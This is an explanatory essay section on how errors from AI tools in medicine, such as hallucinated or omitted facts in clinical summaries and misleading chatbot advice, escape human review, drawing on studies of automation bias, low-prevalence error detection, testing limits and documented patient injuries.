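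The timing of AI advice also affects how much people rely on it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics of one of its studies, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before making up their own minds, and that the effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues cite research that seems to conflict with this, in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones barely helped. The two results are compatible if early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong.

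### What a citation adds

With retrieval-augmented generation, a model can cite a source for each answer. Many developers regard this as the main safeguard against plausible errors in medicine because they assume a visible source encourages doctors to check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined what physicians do with such citations.

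The researchers built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin diseases. It first searches a collection of documents, which for this experiment were 72 clinical guidelines and a standard textbook. A language model then checks whether the passages are sufficient. If they aren't, CORA rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in total. The ten best passages go to a second model, here Meta's Llama-4 Scout, which picks an answer and lists the passages it used.

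Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each worked through 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. For every question, a physician

- chose an answer alone;
- saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, and marked each passage as supporting that answer or not;
- kept or changed the original choice.

The instructions, repeated above every rating, told physicians to judge the support separately from whether they thought the answer was correct.

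Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed level and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and overturned 23 right ones, which is a good exchange by most standards. But an average of this kind mixes two skills, taking good advice and resisting bad advice, so the researchers measured them separately with a pair of ratios from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

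relative AI reliance = switched to the AI's answer / all decisions where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = kept their own answer / all decisions where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong

An ideal user would score 100% on both. Someone who always copied the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians scored 64.3% (110 of 171) and 64.6% (31 of 48), so they were far from deferring blindly. Chanda and colleagues found that the pattern differed sharply depending on whether the physician had marked at least one citation as supporting CORA's answer.

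| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When no citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians almost always stood by their own. When one did, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These two groups account for 17 of the 23 overturned answers. (In the other six, physician and CORA must both have been right at first, so wrong advice cannot explain the change.)

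Physicians who switched to CORA's answer when a citation appeared to support it were making a good bet, so it would be unfair to call them gullible. In decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) with apparent support and in 50 of 75 (67%) without it. If anything, physicians were too suspicious of answers without a supportive citation. CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so copying it every time would have beaten the physicians' 82.6%. But it would also have overturned all 48 of their correct answers in the cases where CORA was wrong, instead of 17. That tradeoff is worth making on an exam, but whether it is worth making in a hospital depends on what the 48 errors would do to patients.

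Strictly, a source cannot support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians saw passages that covered the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. The false entry "Drug allergy: amoxicillin", for example, could cite the hospital note "Rash on day three of amoxicillin". The note would be genuine and relevant, and a hurried reader might well take it as proof of an allergy.

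These two figures are based on 23 and 25 decisions, so their 95% confidence intervals are wide (17% to 53% and 79% to 100%), although they do not overlap. A larger problem is that support was not randomly assigned. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously, in which case their ratings would reflect their deference rather than cause it.

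The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it cannot show that citations made physicians easier to mislead. Citations may have helped on balance, since visibly irrelevant sources led physicians to avoid nearly every wrong answer they accompanied. The experiment also cannot separate CORA's help from the benefit of thinking again. To resolve this, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it, and with no passages.

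Some features of the design probably made the physicians more careful than they would be at work. They had to give their own answer before seeing CORA's and rate every citation before continuing, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences for them. The researchers also hid the titles of the guidelines and the textbook, which might have lent the passages extra authority. A doctor on a busy ward may notice only that a reference is there. In earlier research that Chanda and colleagues cite, citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked them at random, though the participants were not experts.

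### Fluency itself

These experiments can show that people fall for fluent text only if the researchers varied how fluent the text was. Both groups in the trial by Qazi and colleagues received fluent text, so fluency cannot explain the difference between them, even though NEJM Clinician introduces the trial by asking how vulnerable physicians are to a "fluency trap".

| Experiment | What varied | What the result concerns |
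|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Whether a suggested category was right | Any wrong advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | Whether ChatGPT's advice was right | Any wrong advice |
| Gaube and colleagues | Whether advice was right, and its label | Any wrong advice, whether from a machine or a person |
| Spitzer and colleagues | The format of the explanation | The form of the advice, partly mixed with its accuracy |
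| Chanda and colleagues | How well citations seemed to support the answer, as physicians rated it | Apparent evidence |

None of these researchers gave people the same wrong answer in more and less fluent wording. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found no study that had tested this directly.

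The closest evidence is a study described in DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), in which 300 members of the public rated AI-written medical answers as more trustworthy than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong. They did not know who had written each answer, so something in the text must have influenced them. That may have been fluency, but AI answers can also differ from doctors' in length, tone and detail. People may also trust an answer without acting on it.

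Sánchez suggests another way text might mislead, which has more to do with the effort of checking it than with how persuasive it sounds. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but a doctor checking a written diagnosis has to do much the same reasoning needed to reach one from scratch. Doctors may then be unable to tell good advice from bad, and reject some of the good. That would explain the results of a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But the trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

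More cautious wording might also help. The physicians in the X-ray experiment were less confident in their diagnoses when they were wrong, so a tool could have reinforced doubts that many of them already had. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred advice that expressed uncertainty, and were more likely to follow sensible advice when they knew how confident the adviser was. A model removes that information when it states a possible finding as fact.

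### Learning from errors that people can see

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether users lose misplaced trust in a system as they watch it fail. The study involved 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. Depending on their group, they saw it fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

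Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them. Average bids fell from 27 cents among people who had seen one error to 24 cents among those who had seen three and 21 cents among those who had seen five.

People react to errors, but not by much. With a 50-cent reward, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25. Participants lowered their bids by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20. However, they had to write their own instructions and may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool, which would also explain why the bids started so low.

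Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple is harder to predict. The bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If the same holds for language models, a user who sees a model miscount the letters in a word may not become more cautious about its medical advice.

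The participants could see every failure because they could compare the output with the intended diagram. But if a doctor avoids amoxicillin because of a false entry and the patient recovers on another drug, the doctor never finds out that the program was wrong and has no reason to trust it less next time.

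## How rare errors add up to harm

A doctor who never learns that an allergy entry was false cannot judge the program by its failures. A hospital that uses the program for every patient can at least estimate how many there are. The number of injuries to expect is

H = N × e × m × h

- N is the number of outputs.
- e is the error rate, the share of outputs that contain an error.
- m is the share of those errors that pass every check and that someone acts on.
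- h is the chance that such an undetected error injures someone.

A lower error rate reduces harm only if the other three factors stay the same, and they may not. In an invented example, a hospital replaces its model with a better one, and the reviewers grow tired or trusting because they now seldom find anything wrong. Staff act on every output the reviewers approve.

| | Old model | Better model |
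|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors | 2,000 | 500 |
| Share caught | 90% | 50% |
| Undetected errors | 200 | 250 |
| Injuries, if 1 undetected error in 100 injures someone | 2 | 2.5 |

In this example, the better model makes a quarter as many errors, but the share missed rises from 10% to 50%. That is above the 40% at which the two models would do equal harm, so the better model does more harm.

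Growth in volume can also outweigh a drop in the error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency where AI-assisted development triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half, even though each review is more accurate. A hospital that starts summarising every outpatient visit because summaries have become easy to produce faces much the same problem.

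### Do people catch fewer errors when errors are rare?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised this worry about process plants and flight decks, where designers automated the routine work and left a person to watch for faults. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a plausible error is not obvious.

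Visual search experiments have measured part of this. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports the results of a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people looked for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of the displays. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Displays with a target | Targets missed | Missed targets per 1,000 displays |
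|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, keeping cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same images in a single session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The second reading also differed in that it took place in a laboratory with no patients at stake, but one would expect that to make people less careful.

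People in these studies demand more evidence before they report a target, but they don't seem to get worse at telling one from its surroundings. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a shift towards answering "absent" of about 1.8 standard deviations, with no clear change in the ability to discriminate. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift is probably smaller, since there were signs of publication bias. The shift was also stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which reviewers of medical notes rarely do.

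The share missed rises as targets become rare, but far too slowly to produce the result in the invented example. In Wolfe's study, when targets became ten times rarer, the share missed less than doubled, and the total number of misses fell steeply. If reviewing notes were like searching displays, the better model would be safer.

Reviewing differs from searching, though, because the reviewer knows that a machine has already done the task. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, had people monitor a simulated aviation display while flying by hand. At realistic levels of reliability, they became severely worse at noticing failures, and they got worse still with experience. The closest evidence that better advice can lead to worse decisions overall comes from hiring. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, randomly gave 181 professional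 recruiters AI advice of differing quality, or none, and told them which kind they had. Those with better AI judged candidates less accurately than those with worse AI, put in less effort, and were more likely simply to pick the recommended candidate. The advice came from a predictive algorithm rather than a language model, and the decisions were not safety-critical.

### What a sensible reviewer would do

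Checking less when errors are rare need not be laziness. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs minutes spent checking against the minutes that an escaped error will cost someone later. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, κ (kappa) the average time needed to find an error that is there, R the cost of repairing it and c the cost if it escapes. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still hides an error is q × e^(−V/κ), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Another minute finds a remaining error with a probability of about 1/κ and saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should therefore stop when

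q × e^(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R)

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an error. The right side does not contain q, so a better model makes the work faster but no safer, until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, the share is 0.85% whether the model errs in 2% of drafts or 20%.

In the invented example, the theory predicts that a reviewer who lets 200 errors through with the old model would also let 200 through with the better one, by catching 60% of them instead of 90%. That number would rise to 250 if the reviewer believed the new model erred in 0.4% of outputs when the true rate was 0.5%. If people behave as the theory predicts, slightly too much trust in the better model is therefore enough to let more errors through than before. A reviewer who bore the full harm of a patient's injury would set c very high and check almost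 everything, but reviewers seldom bear that harm.

Lijo also tested generative AI by having one model check another's briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, the reviewing model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. This shows how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer given explicit costs, but it isn't direct evidence about people.

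The bids that Anthis and colleagues collected in their experiment with generative AI show how far people rely on a tool, not how many errors they miss. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Requiring them to correct the errors they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. So the design of the task and the choice of reviewer matter as well as the error rate.

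The evidence supports the direction of the effect in the example, but not its size. Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. It is unknown whether that share will fall fast enough to leave more undetected errors in total, and the search experiments suggest that it often won't. Higher pay can offset some of the decline, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon calculate that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

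### What testing can establish

A hospital needs many test cases to show that a model's error rate is low. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the hospital must see no errors in enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that takes 2,995 cases, or roughly 3 divided by the rate. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 cases.

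Someone also has to check all those cases and catch the errors that are hard to see. The cases have to resemble real use. Testing a model on three thousand tidy notes from one hospital's skin clinic shows little about how it would perform in an emergency ward where half the medication history is missing. If the developer updates the model, the old result no longer strictly applies.

Engineers have worked with such numbers for decades. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, grades protective functions, such as emergency shutdowns, by how often they are allowed to fail dangerously when needed. The last column applies the rule of 3.

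| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures allowed, per demand | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

For functions that run continuously, level 4 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing that by testing a single system would take about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years. The comparison gives only an idea of scale, because a medical summary is not a protective function as the standard defines it, and most errors in summaries are not dangerous failures. For software, the standard prescribes methods of design and verification rather than relying on counts of test failures. Many of these methods assume that engineers can specify what the program should do and inspect how it does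 it, which is hard with a language model.

In 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the limits of testing software against requirements such as one failure in a billion hours for flight control. They calculated that if all you know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about 50%. Confidence that a program will run safely for a long time therefore requires a test of comparable length or strong evidence of another kind. They doubted that experience with similar programs, good development practice or backup versions could provide strong enough evidence for such strict requirements. By the same reasoning, a hospital that knows only that a program's first 3,000 summaries were correct has roughly even odds of getting through the next 3,000 without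 an error.

This is less hopeless for medicine than for aircraft, because useful medical tools don't need an error rate as low as one in a billion. But a model that has only just passed the 3,000-case test could still make nearly 100 errors a year if it produces 100,000 outputs in that time.

### One model at many sites

Suppose 100 hospitals each run a 1% risk in any year that their summaries will systematically turn "drug reaction" into "drug allergy". If the risks are independent, about one hospital a year has the problem. If all 100 use the same model and the fault lies in the model, the average is the same, but no hospital is harmed in most years and all 100 are harmed at once about once a century.

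Shared faults also weaken checks, which raises the average number of errors that get through. If a doctor and a pharmacist each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. If both rely on the same model, and it misses 10%, the second check may catch nothing more, and 10% get past. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that in peer review, the errors of several human reviewers partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors.

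However, human errors are not always independent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. Voting helps only if most voters are usually right, and the rarity of cancerous cells had biased the students towards answering "normal". When 25% of the cells were cancerous, voting reduced the misses.

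Shared faults also have an advantage. Unlike a tired doctor's slip, an error that recurs at 100 sites leaves a pattern that someone can find if the sites pool their reports. A single correction then fixes it at all of them.

### Compared with people working alone

None of these figures is a reason to reject a tool until someone has counted the errors people make without it. The specialist radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed almost a third of the inserted cancers during their ordinary work, though other readers had already missed some of those cancers once. In the invented example, if doctors who wrote their own summaries left 400 undetected errors in 100,000, both models would be an improvement, and the difference between 200 and 250 would matter less.

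People working with AI can be more or less accurate than people working without it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed legal cases with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people without one, and generally faster. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants received a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities. Those with AI were also faster, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

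Counting errors is still not enough, because a tool may replace many small errors with a few grave ones. The quantity to compare, with the tool and without it, is

N × the sum, over every kind of error, of e × m × h × s

where s is the severity of the injury. If the 400 human errors were mostly missing details and the model's 200 were on average three times as harmful, the model would do more damage, by 600 units to 400. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, where physicians corrected 110 answers and spoiled 23, the AI's help did net harm only if the new mistakes were, on average, more than 4.8 times as serious as the old.

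Lijo proposes measuring the difference by having independent auditors examine finished work from both groups without knowing which had the tool. Auditors' results can then be compared with the time saved. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall if correcting each of those errors takes less than 600 minutes. This test is workable for a wrong figure in a business report, but it is much harder to apply to a wrong drug, because the error may kill a patient and the 18 minutes saved may have gone to treating another.

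## Errors in medical records and medical advice

Medical researchers have mostly measured the error rate, which is one of the four factors that determine how many people an AI tool injures. Their figures range from under 2% to over 40%, partly because some researchers calculate the share of sentences that contain errors and others the share of documents.

### Summaries inside the hospital record

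Epic, an American company whose software stores patients' records for many hospitals, makes IP Insights, a tool that summarises the notes on a patient. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated it at a group of seven hospitals in a preprint of August 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 encounters with patients. The researchers divided 671 of the summaries into 40,452 single statements and used another AI system to detect hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of the statements, or about seven of the 60 in an average summary.

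Yesil Science concludes that nearly one in eight clinical facts was fabricated, but the detector can be wrong too. Physicians checked it on five summaries containing 295 statements and disagreed with it on about nine. If all nine were false alarms, and the detector did no better elsewhere, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong. If all nine were hallucinations it missed, the true rate would be nearer 15%. Five summaries are too few to tell which is closer to the truth. False alarms are a real possibility. Gao and other researchers at Duke University built a tool for searching patients' records and found that the record supported most of the claims an automated judge had marked as errors. Such a rate also counts a wrong date for a routine blood test the same as a wrong drug.

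On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes are so repetitive that a few may contain nearly everything that matters. But a skipped note could contain the only mention of a bad reaction to an anaesthetic, and checking the summary for hallucinations wouldn't reveal the omission. When summaries were regenerated, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so what a doctor learned about a patient depended partly on which version the tool produced.

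Nearly all the clinicians surveyed (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science takes the second figure as a sign of scepticism, but it is also rather alarming that almost half were comfortable with so little checking.

Epic generated an earlier version of its summaries with the GPT-4 model that OpenAI released in March 2023. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten physicians on 147 of these summaries. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other false statements five times. In one of the five, a note described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as "severe", but the summary called it "moderate". Doctors consider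 replacing the valve much sooner when the narrowing is severe.

The physicians were trying out the tool rather than auditing it, so these counts include only what they happened to notice. Omissions would have been the hardest to notice, which makes the 46 more striking. Some occurred because the tool could process only 8,192 tokens, including its own output, and in one case it had room for just two notes. Newer models can process far more, but that would not have helped the patient whose doctors were considering a kidney transplant. The tool left this out even though it had processed the note that mentioned it.

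### Errors per sentence and errors per note

The check by Asgari and colleagues is more thorough, because doctors compared all 450 of GPT-4's notes with the consultation transcripts, sentence by sentence. Later articles, such as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, quote the results as a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The first is a share of the sentences the model wrote (191 of 12,999), while the second is a share of the sentences in the transcripts (about 1,700 of nearly 50,000). There were therefore about nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission rate is only about twice the hallucination rate.

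A low rate per sentence can still affect a large share of notes. If each sentence has a chance e of being a hallucination, and errors occur independently, the chance that a note of k sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

The notes averaged 29 sentences. If errors occurred independently, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put at least one error in about 35% of notes (1 − 0.9853²⁹). The real share was probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult cases.

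This makes the 1.47% look much closer to a seemingly far worse result. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries, and 47% omitted relevant information. Only a third were free of errors, compared with 10% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the summary that sets out what should happen to the patient next. Most of the errors were minor, with an average potential harm score of 0.57 out of 7, but three scored 4 or more, where 4 stands for potential permanent harm.

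The two studies still differ in their source material and definitions. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese study that used Asgari and colleagues' method, warns against comparing its numbers directly with theirs, which come from English-language primary care consultations.

Stanford physicians tried a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with real patients. According to TechTarget, a system built on the model drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays every night for ten weeks, and 11 hospital physicians could use, edit or ignore the drafts. The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries and judged that 88% had no potential for harm and 1% had moderate potential, epocrates reports.

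| Study | Model or tool | What the rates are shares of | Hallucinated | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | Sentences in the note (hallucinations) or transcript (omissions) | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Kornblith | GPT-4 | Emergency summaries | 42% | 47% |
| Bodanki and colleagues | Epic's IP Insights | Single statements, checked by AI | 11.79% | No rate |
| Stanford | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hospital-stay summaries | 2% | 25% |

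The Stanford physicians also found inaccuracies in 20% of summaries, so although invented content had become rare, distortion and omission had not. The newer model may not account for all of the improvement, because the system performed several steps to produce each draft, and busy physicians who comment on a draft will find fewer errors than reviewers who check it line by line.

### Summaries written by people

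Doctors make mistakes in discharge summaries too. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians reviewed two summaries for each of 100 hospital stays, one by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. They rated the overall quality about the same. But the model's summaries contained 2.9 errors on average, compared with 1.8 in the physicians', and scored higher for potential harm, at 0.84 out of 7 compared with 0.36. Both harm scores are low, but the overall quality ratings did not reflect the difference.

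*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records and found 11 instances of wrong information in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. The reviewers called only one of the AI's 11 a hallucination. In that case, the AI wrote that the patient's dose of metformin, a common diabetes drug, was raised because the diabetes was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse had not yet been done. The AI had correctly reported the higher dose, so checking the prescription would not have revealed the error.

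A doctor usually edits the AI's draft, so the final version is what matters. Jones, Henke and colleagues (2025) studied this at NYU Langone Health in New York, using 100 admissions and a tool built into Epic's software. Junior doctors changed less of the AI's draft summaries than of those written by physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started with AI. Less editing is therefore not a reliable sign of quality, though vendors could easily present it as one.

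### Sentences that nobody spoke

Programs that write notes from a consultation usually use a speech-recognition system to transcribe the recording and a language model to turn the transcript into a note. Either system can add something that nobody said.

Whisper, a speech-recognition system that OpenAI released in 2022, writes its transcript one token at a time, as a chatbot does, but it predicts each token from the recorded sound as well as the words so far. Clear speech rules out nearly every token except the right one. When there is a pause or a mumbled phrase, the sound rules out very little, so Whisper relies mostly on the words already in the transcript and may write a likely continuation of them. OpenAI trained Whisper on recordings paired with text from the internet, where captions don't always match the sound, so some training examples will have included text for silent stretches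 of audio.

In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues published a test of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription system, on about 13,000 short recordings, many of them of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers classed 38% of these invented passages as harmful, for instance because they described violence. One transcript mentioned a nonexistent treatment called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Invented passages were more common in recordings with long pauses, which people with aphasia need more often. OpenAI has since released newer systems, so the 1% figure is of historical interest only, but the link with long pauses still applies to any system that produces transcripts the way Whisper does.

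Checking a note carefully against its transcript can miss errors in the transcript itself. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors compared each note with its transcript, so a note that faithfully repeated a transcription error would have counted as correct. Finding such an error requires the recording or someone who was in the room.

A more recent study, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, covers both stages together. It reports a trial in outpatient clinics, where 47% of staff who answered a survey had come across hallucinations, and a fifth of that group had come across them frequently. The hallucinations included invented medications, drug allergies, blood pressures and care for an unrelated disease. One doctor complained that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". The 47% is the share of respondents who had seen any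 hallucinations, so it does not measure how often they occur in notes.

### From the record to the advice

A false statement in a medical record can mislead language models as well as doctors who later read it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes an experiment in which researchers planted false advice in medical texts. One discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance. A model that summarises earlier summaries could repeat an error in the same way, and each repetition would make the error look better established.

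Even a correct record can lead to wrong advice if the model misreads it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 pieces of AI advice to clinicians in African primary care. Reviewers found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 (3.4%). In one case, the clinician wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model took it to mean female genital circumcision. In another, it treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A local clinician would spot both mistakes at once. The reviewers rated 83% of responses as fully addressing the clinical problem and another 14% as mostly doing so.

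Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no medical record to check and no training to spot such mistakes. In Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 people in Britain each worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers, who published their plan before collecting the data, randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search.

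| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

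People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, but both groups did so less than half the time.

A model that received the whole scenario almost always named a relevant condition, but in conversation with a participant it did so only about two thirds of the time, often because the participant had told it too little. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor would have asked about them.

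The other loss, at least as large, was that participants left a relevant condition out of their final answer about half the time or more, even when it had come up in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named, 38.7% were on the list, so they chose among the suggestions scarcely better than chance, evidently because the wrong ones looked about as good to them as the right ones.

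Sometimes the error came from the model itself. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. That is sensible advice for a migraine, so a layperson would have no reason to suspect it was wrong.

Even when the models were given all the facts, they recommended the right level of care only 56% of the time, so better conversation would not have prevented every error. Participants in every group also tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

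None of the participants in the experiment were ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or panic. The data also date from August to October 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. They may ask for missing details and commit to one clear recommendation, which would address both breakdowns. Higher exam scores alone wouldn't show that they do, because in several scenarios a model answered over 80% of the related exam questions correctly while its users got under 20% of their answers right. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the participants. These simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each scenario did not predict how real people would do. Only another trial with people can show how much has improved.

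### Documented injuries

A few patients have been harmed. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. To remove chloride from his diet, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. Within a day of arriving, he had worsening paranoia and hallucinations, and he spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered.

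The physicians never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not tell what he had asked. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which a doctor presumably would have asked. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been correct for a question the man did not mean to ask.

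In 2024 Saenger and colleagues reported a second case, in which a patient relied on ChatGPT's mistaken assessment of his symptoms. He was having a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that often precedes a stroke. The mistake considerably delayed his treatment.

Case reports can show how an injury happened but not how often such injuries happen, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. They also overrepresent errors that are easy to trace. A patient can tell the doctor that they consulted a chatbot, but it is much harder to trace an injury to a false line in a medical record.

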